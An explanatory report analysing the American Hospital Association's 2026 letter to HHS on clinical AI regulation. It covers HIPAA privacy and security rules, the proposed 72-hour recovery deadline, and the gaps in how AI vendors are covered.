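# The American Hospital Association's 2026 letter to HHS on rules for clinical AI

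## The HHS request and the hospital association's answer

The American Hospital Association (AHA) is a U.S. trade association of nearly 5,000 hospitals, health systems and other care organizations. It lobbies for them by commenting on proposed federal rules and writing to members of Congress about bills. Its recent letters concern laboratory fees, drug discounts, visa charges, crowded emergency departments and artificial intelligence.

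On February 23, 2026, the AHA wrote to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which had asked the public how it could speed the use of AI in clinical care. The AHA urged HHS to fit its AI policy into existing health regulation, remove parts of that regulation, and keep clinicians involved in decisions that deny patients care. An AHA column about the letter quoted the letter's examples of the technology: software that listens to a medical visit and helps write the notes, chatbots that help with scheduling and triage, and algorithms that help clinicians interpret images.

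HHS is the federal department responsible for health care, and its divisions hold most of the powers at issue. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, including some software. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, and oversees Medicaid, the program for people with low incomes. The Office for Civil Rights enforces health privacy law and bans on discrimination. A smaller office, ONC, certifies the software hospitals and doctors use to keep patient records. (HHS called it ASTP/ONC in documents from 2024 to early 2026.) A hospital that buys a single AI tool for reading scans may deal with several of these divisions. The FDA decides whether the tool may go on sale, the Office for Civil Rights enforces privacy law for the patient data it uses, and CMS decides whether Medicare pays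 extra for its use.

### What HHS asked

HHS announced its request on December 19, 2025, and published it in the Federal Register (2025) on December 23, signed by Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Earlier that month the department had issued an AI strategy that dealt mainly with its own internal operations. The request extended the effort to the firms that build AI tools, the hospitals and doctors that buy them, and their patients. ONC ran the exercise with the deputy secretary's office. ASTP/ONC's post *HHS Wants Your Ideas to Accelerate AI in Clinical Care* described the subject as "one big question": what would happen if the whole department worked toward faster adoption?

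A request for information, or RFI, is a published call for comments that creates no rule and commits the agency to nothing. congress.wiki's *Request for Information* (2026) lists the docket as "Nonrulemaking", with 447 comments. HHS promised to consider every comment that arrived by the February 23 deadline but said it would not answer them individually. To change a binding regulation, HHS ordinarily has to publish a proposed text, take comments on it, and then issue a final rule with its reasons. Only Congress can remove a duty set by statute. An RFI can still give officials evidence and draft ideas before they settle on a proposal. It also puts the positions of interested groups on the public record, where others can compare them with what those groups say elsewhere.

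HHS named three policy tools: regulation, reimbursement, and research and development. Its stated aim was a "forward-leaning, industry-supportive, and secure approach" to adoption. The department had therefore already decided that clinical AI should spread faster, and it wanted advice on how to achieve this. Its goals included more public trust, less uncertainty for innovators, lower costs and better health outcomes.

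HHS wanted its approach to regulation to be predictable and "proportionate to any risks presented", while protecting patients and keeping their records confidential. It also asked how it might invest in research, including through partnerships with companies, to move AI from concept to clinical use.

HHS was much blunter about payment. It criticized fee-for-service medicine, in which an insurer pays separately for each service a patient receives. It wrote that coverage decisions under such government-designed systems are slow and that "rarely does covering new innovations reduce net spending." It contrasted these systems with a hypothetical payer that bears the long-term cost of a person's health and so has its own reason to pay for whatever works best. The headline of the December 19 announcement expressed the same idea, promising to use AI to "deflate health care costs." HHS's search for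 technology that would lower health care spending is awkward for a hospital association, because a good part of that spending is hospital revenue.

HHS then asked ten numbered questions, of which question 2 bears most directly on the AHA's case. HHS asked which regulations, payment policies or programs it should change to encourage effective use of AI, and requested "specific changes and applicable Code of Federal Regulations citations." The Code of Federal Regulations (CFR) is the compiled body of federal rules, and a citation such as 42 CFR Part 2 identifies the text that an agency can amend. The request for citations somewhat favors complaints about existing rules over calls for new ones, because a commenter can't cite a rule that doesn't exist.

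Questions 3 and 4 concerned AI tools that are not medical devices, a distinction that follows from the FDA's legal powers. An algorithm that marks a suspected tumor on a scan is usually a device, and its maker needs FDA authorization to sell it, while a program that drafts office visit notes usually is not a device. HHS acknowledged that clinical use of non-device tools may raise new legal problems, including liability, indemnification (who covers whose losses), privacy and security. It asked what role it should play, "if any", and how best to evaluate these tools before and after they go into use. In Question 5, HHS asked what private bodies might do through accreditation, certification and industry-run testing.

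In its remaining questions, HHS asked what the biggest barriers to adoption are, who inside a health care organization decides to adopt a tool, where tools had met or missed expectations on performance and cost, how better data exchange would help, what research to fund, and what patients and caregivers hope for and fear.

### What the AHA answered

The AHA's summary of its February letter lists four recommendations. HHS should coordinate AI policy with existing frameworks and use them to avoid redundancy. It should remove regulatory barriers to developing and deploying AI tools. It should adopt policies that make AI use safe and effective. It should also align incentives and address infrastructure gaps.

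The February letter appears mostly to restate a settled position, this time to the department with the most power to act on it. The AHA said the letter built on comments it had already sent to the White House, the FDA and CMS, and the four headings closely follow those in its White House letter from four months earlier.

Becker's Hospital Review reported in *AHA urges HHS to align AI rules with existing healthcare regulations* that the AHA asked HHS to withdraw a 2024 proposal to tighten the security rule for health data. Among other things, the proposal would give hospitals 72 hours to restore their systems after a cyberattack. In October the AHA had asked only that HHS make the proposal's requirements voluntary. In the letter, the AHA also asked for federal privacy law to override more state law and for an end to the remaining rules, in 42 CFR Part 2, that require separate handling of addiction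 treatment records.

The association's other requests would add duties, but only for parties other than hospitals. It wants insurers to involve clinicians in any decision that denies care in whole or in part, and to be more open about how they use algorithms. It wants vendors that handle protected health information, including AI developers, to meet the same privacy and security standards as organizations already covered by federal privacy law. It also wants standards for monitoring AI-enabled medical devices after they enter use, scaled to the risk of the device.

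The AHA argued that Medicare's payment structures do not fully account for the cost of AI. The costs it listed included software, data storage, maintenance, cybersecurity insurance and the time clinicians spend validating tools. It also said that payment for AI should not come at the expense of other medical services, which is hard to reconcile with the department's hope for lower spending.

The AHA also addressed liability, which HHS had raised in question 3. *What Clinical Groups Told HHS They Need to Accelerate AI Adoption* (Healthcare Innovation, 2026) quotes the relevant passages. The AHA wrote that many parties contribute to an AI system and that "providers are just one of many sources." Developers may treat parts of an algorithm as proprietary, which makes it hard for a hospital to find a flaw in the model, a mismatch between the training data and its own patients, or "drift", a change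 in the tool's performance over time. The AHA conceded that much of the law on this issue consists of court decisions and state malpractice statutes, but it saw a role for HHS in supporting "reasonable standards for developer transparency and post-deployment monitoring". It also asked for formal ways for providers to give their views as the department addresses new liability problems.

HHS had asked for regulations it might amend, but some of the AHA's largest requests concern statutes, so HHS could grant only some of them by itself. It can withdraw its own proposal and, within statutory limits, revise Medicare payment rules and the rules for private Medicare plans. Only Congress can displace state privacy law more widely or remove what remains of the addiction-records rules, and the AHA asked the administration to work with Congress on both. Extending health privacy law to new kinds of company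 would probably take legislation too, because the statute specifies which organizations it binds.

### The argument from redundancy

The AHA explained its reasoning for the first recommendation most fully in an October 27, 2025, letter to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (AHA, 2025). That office had issued its own request for comments on regulatory reform for AI.

The AHA began its answer with cost, writing that more than a quarter of US health spending, over $1 trillion a year, goes to administrative tasks, and that nearly 40% of hospitals operate with negative margins. Some have cut services or closed. The AHA argued that unnecessary regulation adds to the burden, so a new rule needs a good reason.

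The AHA argued that AI policy "should not be considered in a vacuum" because it overlaps with subjects that already have their own regulatory frameworks. The letter gives a partial list of six such subjects. Because of this overlap, the AHA said, separate AI frameworks could add redundancy and inefficiency. It said agencies should therefore synchronize AI policy with the existing frameworks, and clarify or remove the parts of those frameworks that get in the way.

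The table gives the six frameworks as the AHA described them in October, beside what it has asked for in each area.

| Area | Existing framework the AHA cited | What the AHA wants |
|---|---|---|
| Data privacy | HIPAA, the federal baseline for protecting personal health information | Override differing state laws; hold vendors outside HIPAA to the same standards |
| Cybersecurity | The National Institute of Standards and Technology's cybersecurity framework and HHS's cybersecurity performance goals, both voluntary | Keep these practices voluntary; no new mandatory requirements for hospitals |
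| Premarket testing | FDA rules on testing the safety and efficacy of software that counts as a medical device | Add standards for checking tools after deployment |
| Transparency | ONC's transparency requirements for AI in certified health software | Support for transparency standards in certification |
| Anti-discrimination | Office for Civil Rights rules against discriminatory AI tools, binding on recipients of federal funds | No change requested in the October letter |
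| Access to care | CMS rules that AI cannot "act alone" to end or deny services in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of Medicare | Independent review by a trained clinician of every recommendation to deny care |

As the right-hand column shows, the AHA wants looser rules in some areas and firmer ones in others. It endorsed the White House office's remark that the benefits of AI "cannot be done through complete deregulation".

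The cost figures are weaker evidence than their place at the start of the argument suggests. The trillion dollars covers all kinds of administration, and the AHA did not estimate how much of it comes from federal rules, let alone from rules that affect AI. Later in the letter, it described commercial insurers' demands as a key driver of hospitals' excessive administrative costs. These demands include eligibility checks, billing, appeals and prior authorization, which requires the insurer to approve a service before the patient receives it. If the AHA is right about insurers, part of the solution to administrative waste is to regulate them more.

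A harder problem is that overlapping rules are not necessarily redundant. Two rules are redundant only when they impose the same duty on the same party, and the six frameworks differ a great deal in what they cover. The two cybersecurity standards are voluntary, so a binding rule would not duplicate them. ONC's requirements apply to certified software, and the FDA's apply to devices. The CMS rule covers Medicare Advantage plans, but the AHA's October complaint extended to commercial insurers generally. Many of those insurers' customers have coverage through an employer, which the CMS rule does not reach.

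The White House office had raised a version of this objection in its own request. It observed that rules for devices, telehealth and privacy "were designed around human clinicians and discrete medical device updates." Such rules may fit badly when software changes continuously. The AHA quoted the passage and did not dispute it. It replied that AI policy nonetheless touches many areas with established rules, which is true but leaves open how well those rules fit.

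The AHA has admitted gaps more readily in other correspondence. It told the FDA on December 1, 2025, that AI-enabled devices bring problems such as bias, hallucinations (false output presented as fact) and drift that are "not yet fully accounted for" in the existing framework for devices. In a letter to the FDA about the same class of products, the AHA gave the example of adverse event reports, which manufacturers must file with the agency. The reporting tool has categories only for malfunction, injury and death, so manufacturers have no field for recording that an algorithm has become unstable or that the patients it now serves differ from those in its training data. The AHA suggested adding such fields.

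The AHA made its broadest concession in a reply to Representative Ami Bera, who had asked about AI in health care. It wrote that adapting familiar frameworks could be more efficient than starting from scratch, but that "if, or perhaps when," they prove inadequate, Congress might have to amend them or create new ones.

Read with these passages, the argument becomes more modest and easier to defend. It is a presumption that regulators should try the existing rule first, repair it if it falls short, and write a new one if repair fails. That order makes practical sense because hospitals already employ people who know the existing rules, the agencies have staff to enforce them, and a second set of definitions for the same data or device would likely cause conflicts. For example, adding a few reporting fields to a form that manufacturers already file is better than building a separate AI incident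 system alongside it. But the presumption can be wrong in a particular case, and calling a new rule "redundant" in advance doesn't establish whether it is.

The AHA's interests also help explain which rules it wants loosened. As users of AI, hospitals want developers to disclose how tools work and to keep testing them. Federal agencies regulate hospitals, so the AHA resists new security duties and the cost of complying with many state laws at once. Hospitals depend partly on Medicare payments, so they have a reason to ask for AI funding and to oppose taking it from payments for other services. They also bill insurers, whose denials reduce hospital revenue and deprive patients of care. The AHA's support for a rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule is sound when the burden falls on others, and its opposition needs checking when its members would bear that burden. These interests don't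 make its requests wrong, and a hospital may know better than anyone that a recovery deadline is unworkable.

### HIPAA in outline

Several of the disputes involve HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. HHS has written the main federal rules on health data under this law. The Privacy Rule governs when an organization may use or disclose a person's health information. The Security Rule requires safeguards for electronic health information, such as controls on who can open a record. The Breach Notification Rule requires an organization to notify the affected people and HHS after a breach of unsecured health information. The AHA has asked HHS to drop the duty to report breaches that affect fewer than 500 people. The Office for Civil Rights enforces all three rules.

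HIPAA applies to two groups. "Covered entities" are health insurers, most health care providers, and clearinghouses, which convert billing data between formats. "Business associates" are firms that handle protected data on a covered entity's behalf, such as a company that stores a hospital's records. "Protected health information" is identifiable health data that these organizations hold. Data stripped of identifying details to the Privacy Rule's standard falls outside this definition, which matters to developers who want to train models on health records.

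Because HIPAA applies to organizations, the same information can gain or lose protection as it moves between them. Suppose a hospital hires a company whose AI software drafts notes from recorded visits. The company is a business associate, so it must follow the Security Rule and have a contract with the hospital that limits what it may do with the recordings. If the patient later downloads the finished note and pastes it into a consumer chatbot, the chatbot's operator is generally neither a covered entity nor a business associate, so HIPAA does not govern what it does with the note. Other laws may, but they vary. The AHA is referring to this gap when it says that certain AI vendors may not meet HIPAA's definitions and should face similarly rigorous standards.

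HIPAA generally preempts, or displaces, contrary state laws. The most important exception preserves state laws that protect privacy more strictly, so HIPAA sets a minimum standard. A hospital system that operates in several states must meet the federal standard everywhere and any stricter state standard where it applies. The AHA calls the result a patchwork. It argues that the variation raises costs, hampers the use of a common electronic record, and limits the data available for AI, and it wants Congress to enact "a full preemption provision". Such a provision would make the federal standard the maximum as well, and patients in stricter states would lose the additional protections their legislatures had enacted.

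The AHA is right that HIPAA covers AI, in the sense that HIPAA's duties apply whatever software an organization uses. But those duties govern how the organization handles data. HIPAA sets no standard for the accuracy of a model's clinical recommendations, so a hospital can comply with every HIPAA rule while using a tool that gives bad medical advice.

### Three questions for each rule

The AHA's presumption in favor of existing rules has to be tested one rule at a time, and the test has three parts.

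The first question is whether an existing rule covers the use of AI in dispute. Existing rules may cover a use only in part, as with the note-drafting software. HIPAA covers the recording, but the FDA usually does not check whether the note is correct. A new standard for storing the recordings would therefore probably duplicate HIPAA, but a standard for the accuracy of the notes would not.

Another question is whether the rule works in practice. A duty may go unenforced, or people may comply with it without achieving its purpose. For example, a clinician who approves whatever the software recommends may meet the wording of a rule that calls for human review. The text of the regulation can't show whether the rule works, so the evidence has to come from audits, breach reports, appeals and studies of how tools perform.

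The last part is whether the rule will stay in force. An agency can repeal or weaken a regulation while commenters are citing it as the reason no new one is needed. On February 27, 2026, four days after answering the RFI, the AHA (2026) wrote to HHS again about a proposed rule subtitled "ASTP/ONC Deregulatory Actions to Unleash Prosperity". The provisions it would remove or change included transparency requirements for AI in certified health software, one of the six frameworks on the AHA's October list.

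## Security duties for hospitals and for AI vendors

The AHA wants HHS to keep the existing federal data security rule and withdraw the stricter version it proposed in December 2024. The AHA also wants more of the companies that sell AI to hospitals to have binding security duties. Whether both requests make sense depends on what the existing rule requires and whom it covers.

### The rule in force

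The HIPAA Security Rule dates from 2003, and HHS last revised it in 2013. Its safeguards are administrative, such as staff training; physical, such as locks on server rooms; and technical, such as automatic logoff. Each organization starts with a risk analysis, which covers where its patient data is, what could happen to the data and how much harm would follow. It then has to reduce the risk to a reasonable level. The rule doesn't treat AI separately, so a hospital that connects a model for predicting sepsis to its patient records has to include the model in the analysis, as it would a new billing program.

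The rule labels many of its measures either "required" or "addressable". An organization must assess whether an addressable measure is reasonable and appropriate for it, and adopt the measure if so. If not, it must document why and use an equivalent alternative where that is reasonable. Encryption, which makes data unreadable without a key, is addressable. HHS noted in its proposed update, *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), that an organization can therefore comply with the current rule without encrypting its patient data, if it meets certain conditions.

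That flexibility made sense when encryption was expensive and a single rule had to suit both solo practices and national insurers. HHS now considers encryption affordable and widely available, and notes that many applications have it built in.

HHS also doubts that organizations use the flexibility well. It cites its 2016 and 2017 audits, in which fewer than a third of the audited organizations had properly safeguarded patient data through risk analysis. Those audits are too old to show how hospitals perform in 2026, but they concern the most basic duty in the rule. HHS says its later investigations kept finding organizations that had not documented their security measures.

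HHS enforces the current rule. In June 2026, it announced a settlement with the employee benefit plans of Spencer Gifts, a retail company, after a ransomware investigation (HHS, 2026). Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organization's files until the organization pays.

### What the proposal would change

The central change would remove the addressable category and make every measure mandatory, apart from exceptions written into the rule. The table compares the main duties.

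| Subject | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Addressable | Encrypt all electronic patient data, stored or in transit, with listed exceptions |
| Multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) | Not named, though organizations must verify who is seeking access | Mandatory for systems that hold or affect patient data, with listed exceptions |
| Asset inventory | No separate duty | A written inventory of technology and a map of how patient data moves, with yearly updates |
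| Software patches | No fixed deadline | 15 days for critical risks and 30 for high risks, once a patch is available |
| Testing | Periodic evaluation; testing of contingency plans is addressable | Vulnerability scans every six months; simulated attacks, tests of contingency plans and a compliance audit every year |
| Recovery | A disaster recovery plan with no time limit | Procedures to restore critical systems and data within 72 hours |
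| Vendors | A contract with security assurances | A contract, plus yearly written verification that the vendor has deployed the technical safeguards |

The proposal would let hospitals keep using equipment that can't support modern encryption while they carry out a written plan to move the data elsewhere. A separate encryption exception for FDA-authorized medical devices would cover many AI tools that read scans. For a newer device that its manufacturer still supports, a hospital would satisfy this exception by following the security instructions on the device's label, including updates.

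HHS proposed no separate standard for AI. It discussed AI in a request for information about new technologies, alongside quantum computing and virtual reality. There, HHS says the Security Rule already protects patient data in training sets and prediction models that a covered organization holds. HHS would expect the organization to list such AI software in its inventory. The organization's risk analysis would have to consider which patient data the software can reach and who receives its output.

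Other provisions would affect AI without naming it. A hospital would have to give each user and each "technology asset" a unique identifier, grant access only to those authorized to have it, and record what each one does. An AI agent that opens patient charts to prepare referrals would presumably need its own identifier, so that an investigator could distinguish its actions from those of the nurse who started it. HHS would be fitting a new technology into an existing framework, which is close to what the AHA recommends for AI policy in general, but the AHA objects to how demanding the framework would become.

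HHS estimated that the rule would cost about $9.3 billion in the first year, according to the National Law Review. The HIPAA Journal reports a further $6 billion a year in years two through five, for a total of roughly $33 billion over five years. The first-year figure covers everyone the rule would bind and health plan sponsors, so hospitals would pay only part of it. The full $9.3 billion is less than 1 percent of the $1 trillion in yearly administrative spending that the AHA cited at the start of its case to the White House.

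Small and rural hospitals would have more difficulty than the average suggests, because they would have to buy many of the same tests and tools with far less revenue. The estimate may also be too low. HIT Consultant, summarizing the public comments, reports that cybersecurity experts thought HHS had significantly underestimated the work required for penetration tests (the simulated attacks in the table) and other assessments.

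Makers of records software objected instead to the proposal's vague wording. It calls for encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" and for passwords that follow the advice of "authoritative sources", but it does not say which standards or sources count. In *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026), the EHR Association, the trade group for these companies, accepted that HHS left out specific technologies because they go out of date. But it argued that organizations would have to guess what compliance means, and that HHS already names technical publications in its guidance on breach notices. The association wants HHS to write a clearer mandatory rule, which is a different remedy from the one the AHA seeks.

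### The 72-hour provision

The AHA's main example of an unworkable requirement is a single sentence in the proposal's section on contingency plans. Each organization would have to "Establish (and implement as needed) written procedures to restore loss of" its "critical relevant electronic information systems and data within 72 hours of the loss." (The wording between the two quotations only identifies the owner of the systems, which is the covered entity or business associate.)

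The deadline to restore systems within 72 hours of an incident applies only to critical systems. The AHA's October 2025 letter described it too broadly, as a duty to ensure the restoration of "electronic information systems and data." Each organization would rank its systems in a written analysis and restore the less important ones in that order, with no fixed deadline. Any sensible ranking would count a hospital's patient records and medication orders as critical, but could probably leave out its payroll.

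The description also presents a duty to have procedures as a duty to achieve a result. HHS summarizes the provision as a requirement to establish written procedures. But the words "implement as needed" mean that a written plan alone would not be enough. A hospital still offline on the fourth day would have to explain why its procedures had failed, though the text doesn't make clear whether the delay alone would violate the rule. A hospital's lawyers would probably advise it to treat the 72 hours as a deadline.

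The AHA objected that restoring systems in that time is "not technically feasible". It also said the deadline could increase risk, because hospitals might reconnect their systems before assessing the whole threat and isolating the exposed parts. An intruder who still has access can attack a restored system again.

The attack on the University of Vermont Medical Center in October 2020 strongly supports both objections. An employee had opened an infected file on a work laptop, and the attackers later spread from the laptop into the hospital's network. The hospital shut down its systems, worked on paper, and did not pay a ransom. Its president, Stephen Leffler, later told Congress that the hospital went 28 days without its electronic health record, more than nine times the proposed limit. Technicians had to clean or rebuild about 1,300 servers and 5,000 computers, and the attack cost the hospital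 more than $50 million. Much of the delay came from the work that the AHA fears a deadline would cut short. More recently, Ascension, one of the largest US hospital systems, took about five weeks to restore its records system after an attack in May 2024.

These recoveries don't show how fast a hospital could recover if it had followed the rest of the proposal. Network segmentation, which divides a network into sections so that an intruder in one can't easily reach the others, would leave technicians with fewer machines to clean. A hospital would also learn from yearly recovery tests how long restoration takes before it faces a crisis. But HHS would be asking hospitals to recover in three days when large organizations have recently needed a month or more, so better preparation would have to shorten recovery a great deal.

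The wording makes the problem worse. The 72-hour recovery period starts when the system is lost, and the hospital may not yet know how the attackers got in. The proposed rules on encryption and multifactor authentication include exceptions for emergencies, but the recovery provision does not. The proposal would also require organizations to "eradicate" a security incident, but it does not say that they may finish doing so before the 72 hours run out.

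HHS could fix this and still keep recovery standards. It could count the deadline from when the hospital confirms that its backups and network are clean. It could also apply the deadline to a limited copy of essential records, kept on a separate system, so that doctors could look up allergies, medications and recent test results while the main system stayed offline. The AHA's objection to the sentence HHS wrote is convincing, but it doesn't apply to the preceding criticality analysis. The AHA itself advertised a webinar for December 2, 2026, on protecting patient care and identifying critical systems.

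### Voluntary or binding

More broadly, the AHA objects to making cybersecurity requirements mandatory. It prefers the voluntary performance goals that HHS issued in January 2024. HHS matched its proposed requirements for encryption, separate administrator accounts, and network segmentation to these goals, which also include multifactor authentication. The AHA and HHS therefore agree that a well-run hospital takes these measures, but disagree about whether HHS should be able to penalize one that doesn't.

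The AHA objects, partly on moral grounds, to requirements imposed on hospitals "as if they were at fault" for the success of criminals. But a hospital can be the victim of a crime and still have a duty to take precautions to protect its patients, just as fire codes apply to buildings even though arson is illegal. The Security Rule already imposes such a duty, and the AHA calls HIPAA's standards sound.

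A stronger argument for binding rules is that one hospital's weak security can affect patients at others. When ransomware hit Scripps Health in San Diego in 2021, emergency departments at a neighboring health system received more patients and had longer waits, as Christian Dameff and colleagues reported in 2023. A hospital has little financial reason to consider delays elsewhere when it sets its security budget, and voluntary goals don't change that.

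HHS also concluded that the existing voluntary guidance, though helpful, did not give organizations enough instruction as attacks grew in number and sophistication. Some of that guidance has also not been kept up to date. An HHS program under section 405(d) of the Cybersecurity Act of 2015 writes voluntary security practices for health care. The EHR Association, which wants HHS to rely on that program, notes that it has published nothing new since 2024 and last updated its main publications in 2023. Attackers have since adopted new tools. The AHA told its members about an FBI report of November 13, 2026, on criminals using ARTEX, an open-source AI agent.

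HHS could make a few basic security measures mandatory and encourage the rest through incentives. The law already provides one incentive. Under a 2021 amendment, HHS must consider whether an organization had recognized security practices, such as the 405(d) practices, in place for the previous 12 months when it decides on penalties. This gives hospitals a reason to adopt them without making every omission a violation. Multifactor authentication would be a good candidate for a mandate, since it is relatively cheap and blocks a common route of attack. A poor hospital would still need time or money to comply. HHS proposed a compliance period of about six months, with up to a year to update existing vendor contracts, which is short for an organization that loses money and has old equipment to replace.

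### From "make it voluntary" to "withdraw it"

The AHA moved from asking for voluntary requirements in October 2025 to asking for withdrawal in February 2026. Other provider groups had already urged withdrawal in a December 8 coalition letter published by the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP, 2025). The letter also offered to work with the Trump administration on a replacement. Its signers included the Association of American Medical Colleges and the hospital system Advocate Health.

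The two requests would have almost the same effect on a hospital, because a voluntary version of the proposal would only be another set of recommended practices alongside the performance goals. But while the proposal remains open, HHS can revise it in response to the comments it has received and issue a final rule. If HHS withdrew it, a future administration would have to publish a new proposal and take comments again before issuing a rule.

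HHS has done neither so far. President Trump ordered a regulatory freeze two weeks after the proposal appeared in the Federal Register, and the department received nearly 5,000 comments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. In mid-2026 HHS moved the rule from "final rule stage" to "long term actions" on its official schedule and changed the expected date from May 2026 to July 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) describes such dates as planning estimates, and the HIPAA Journal points out that HHS could act earlier.

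Lawyers at Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) thought it unlikely that HHS would abandon the update, and even less likely that it would issue the text unchanged in July 2027. They also said HHS might combine the security changes with pending changes to the Privacy Rule in one large rule. HHS has since gone ahead with the privacy changes, as Hughes (2026) reported on November 17 in *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*. The security proposal was still pending earlier that month, when the EHR Association wrote that the next step might be a final rule or a new proposal. HHS states on its page about the proposal that the current Security Rule remains in effect during the rulemaking. On HHS's schedule, hospitals will therefore remain under the current rule, with its addressable measures, until at least 2027.

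### Which AI vendors HIPAA already covers

The AHA's request about vendors addresses a real gap, but a narrower one than the phrase "AI vendors" suggests. The request covers companies that "collect, hold or transmit" protected health information. Many of these companies are already business associates, which HHS can penalize directly for violating the Security Rule.

A hospital treating a patient for heart failure may use AI from several companies. One company receives the patient's records on its own servers and predicts the risk of another hospital stay, which makes it a business associate. A second company sells the hospital a program that runs entirely on the hospital's computers, and the company never has access to the data. Selling software does not by itself make a company a business associate, so the hospital alone is responsible for securing the records. If the second company's engineers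 later log in to fix a fault and can see patient files, the company becomes a business associate too. Even specialists find this distinction confusing. HIT Consultant reports that technology vendors commenting on the proposal asked HHS whether makers of electronic health records count as business associates.

A third company trains a new model on records that the hospital has de-identified to HIPAA's standard, so HIPAA does not restrict what the company does with them. The fourth company has no relationship with the hospital. It offers an app that gives advice about heart failure, and the patient tells the hospital to send the records there. Once the company has them, HIPAA no longer applies, although they contain the same diagnoses and test results.

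The AHA's request would make the most difference to companies like the fourth. Its wording obscures this, because health data in a patient's own app is usually no longer legally "protected health information". To achieve what the AHA wants, Congress would have to regulate identifiable health data wherever it goes, or add new kinds of company to the statute. The AHA addresses these companies more directly when it says third parties should be accountable for data they "pull" from hospitals. The privacy changes of November 2026 make this more urgent, because they set rules for sharing records with apps and, according to HHS, will let patients get their records faster.

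The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has a Health Breach Notification Rule for companies outside HIPAA. It applies to vendors of personal health records, certain businesses that work with those vendors, and their service providers. The FTC defines a personal health record as an electronic record of identifiable health information that can draw on multiple sources and is managed mainly for the individual. Amendments that took effect in July 2024 made clear that many health apps qualify. The heart failure app would probably count if it can combine hospital records with readings from the patient's watch. It is less clear whether a general chatbot would count when a patient pastes in one test result.

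Under the FTC rule, a company must tell the people affected by a breach without unreasonable delay and within 60 days. If the breach involves 500 or more people, the company must notify the FTC at the same time. The rule defines a breach to include unauthorized disclosure by the company itself, as well as theft by an outsider. The FTC brought its first case under the rule in 2023 against GoodRx, a prescription discount company that had shared users' health information with advertisers. GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million.

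The rule deals mostly with what happens after a breach and doesn't require a risk analysis, encryption or a recovery plan. The FTC can sue a company whose poor security amounts to an unfair practice, or whose privacy promises are false, but it has no security rules for health apps as detailed as HIPAA's. The AHA is right on this point, since most of the specific federal security requirements for a patient's records can stop applying when the records leave the hospital, even though a leak would do the same harm.

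### What the breach figures show

The AHA supported its request with numbers that it attributed to the HHS Office for Civil Rights. It wrote that the number of people affected by health care data breaches rose from 27 million in 2020 to 259 million in 2024. The number did rise, but the 2020 figure looks low. HHS's annual report to Congress for 2020 counted 656 breaches of at least 500 people each, affecting about 37 million people in all. The 2024 figure may also be slightly low, since totals drawn from HHS's public breach database exceed 270 million, though these totals change as organizations revise their reports. Using HHS's figure for 2020, the increase to 259 million is about sevenfold, compared with more than ninefold using the AHA's numbers.

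Both totals can count the same person more than once, because HHS adds up the number of people affected in each breach. If three companies lose a patient's data in one year, that patient is counted three times.

A single attack also accounts for nearly three-quarters of the AHA's 2024 figure. In February 2024, criminals broke into Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth Group subsidiary that processes claims and payments for much of the US health system. The company eventually reported that the breach had affected about 190 million people. Without it, the 2024 figure would be about 69 million, still well above 2020 but far below the 167 million that HHS reported for 2023. The number of people affected in a given year depends heavily on whether attackers break into one or two very large companies.

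The Change Healthcare attack is good evidence for one part of the AHA's argument, that much of the risk to hospitals lies in other companies' technology. Hospitals had done nothing to cause the attack, yet many could not bill insurers or check patients' coverage for weeks. In an AHA survey that March, 94 percent of responding hospitals reported financial harm, and 74 percent reported direct effects on patient care.

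The attack on Change Healthcare is poor evidence for extending HIPAA to new companies, because HIPAA already covered Change Healthcare. The company was a covered entity because it was a clearinghouse, and it was also a business associate of many hospitals and insurers, so it already had to meet the standards that the AHA wants for AI vendors. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told the Senate Finance Committee in May 2024 that the attackers had used stolen credentials to enter a remote-access portal that lacked multifactor authentication. The current Security Rule does not mention multifactor authentication by name, but the proposal that the AHA wants HHS to withdraw would require it.

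The AHA's breach totals have the same limitation. HIPAA requires the organizations it covers to report breaches to HHS, so the HHS record consists of breaches at those organizations. An app developer outside HIPAA would report a breach to the FTC, if to anyone. The AHA wrote that hackers mostly targeted "non-hospital health care providers", among which it included service and software companies. Even if that is correct, those in the HHS record were already subject to HIPAA. The figures are a reason to strengthen or better enforce the rules for existing business associates. They can't measure the danger from companies that HIPAA leaves out, so the case for covering those companies has to be based on the sensitivity of the data they hold.

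### One standard or two

The AHA's position on the existing Security Rule is consistent. It accepts that the rule binds hospitals and asks HHS to apply the same obligations to other companies that hold the same data. The inconsistency is in its position on new requirements. The AHA says that mandatory cybersecurity requirements wrongly treat hospitals as responsible when hackers succeed. But a software company that hackers attack is also the victim of a crime, so if that is a reason to keep standards voluntary for hospitals, it is also a reason to keep them voluntary for software companies.

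The AHA's more practical reasons could justify some difference between hospitals' duties and vendors'. It says that the main source of risk is third-party technology, not hospitals' primary systems, and that the government should therefore address the whole sector. One compromised vendor can disrupt thousands of hospitals at once, so stricter rules for such vendors would be reasonable. Hospitals that operate at a loss have little money for new security, and no hospital can stop treating patients while it replaces its systems. These are good arguments for stricter duties on the largest vendors and for giving small hospitals more time or financial help, but they are weaker arguments for exempting a large, profitable hospital system from multifactor authentication.

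The HHS proposal that the AHA opposes would apply the same encryption, testing and recovery duties to hospitals, insurers and business associates, including AI companies that hold hospital data. Some of the new duties would give hospitals information that they now lack. A business associate would have to tell its hospital customers within 24 hours of activating its contingency plan, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) called one of the strictest incident reporting deadlines in US law. If a hospital's AI triage service came under attack, the hospital would learn quickly that something was wrong and could disconnect it. Each vendor would also have to supply written proof every year, based on an expert's analysis, that it had put the technical safeguards in place. Collecting that proof from hundreds of vendors would take work, but the hospital would no longer have to rely on a promise in a contract.

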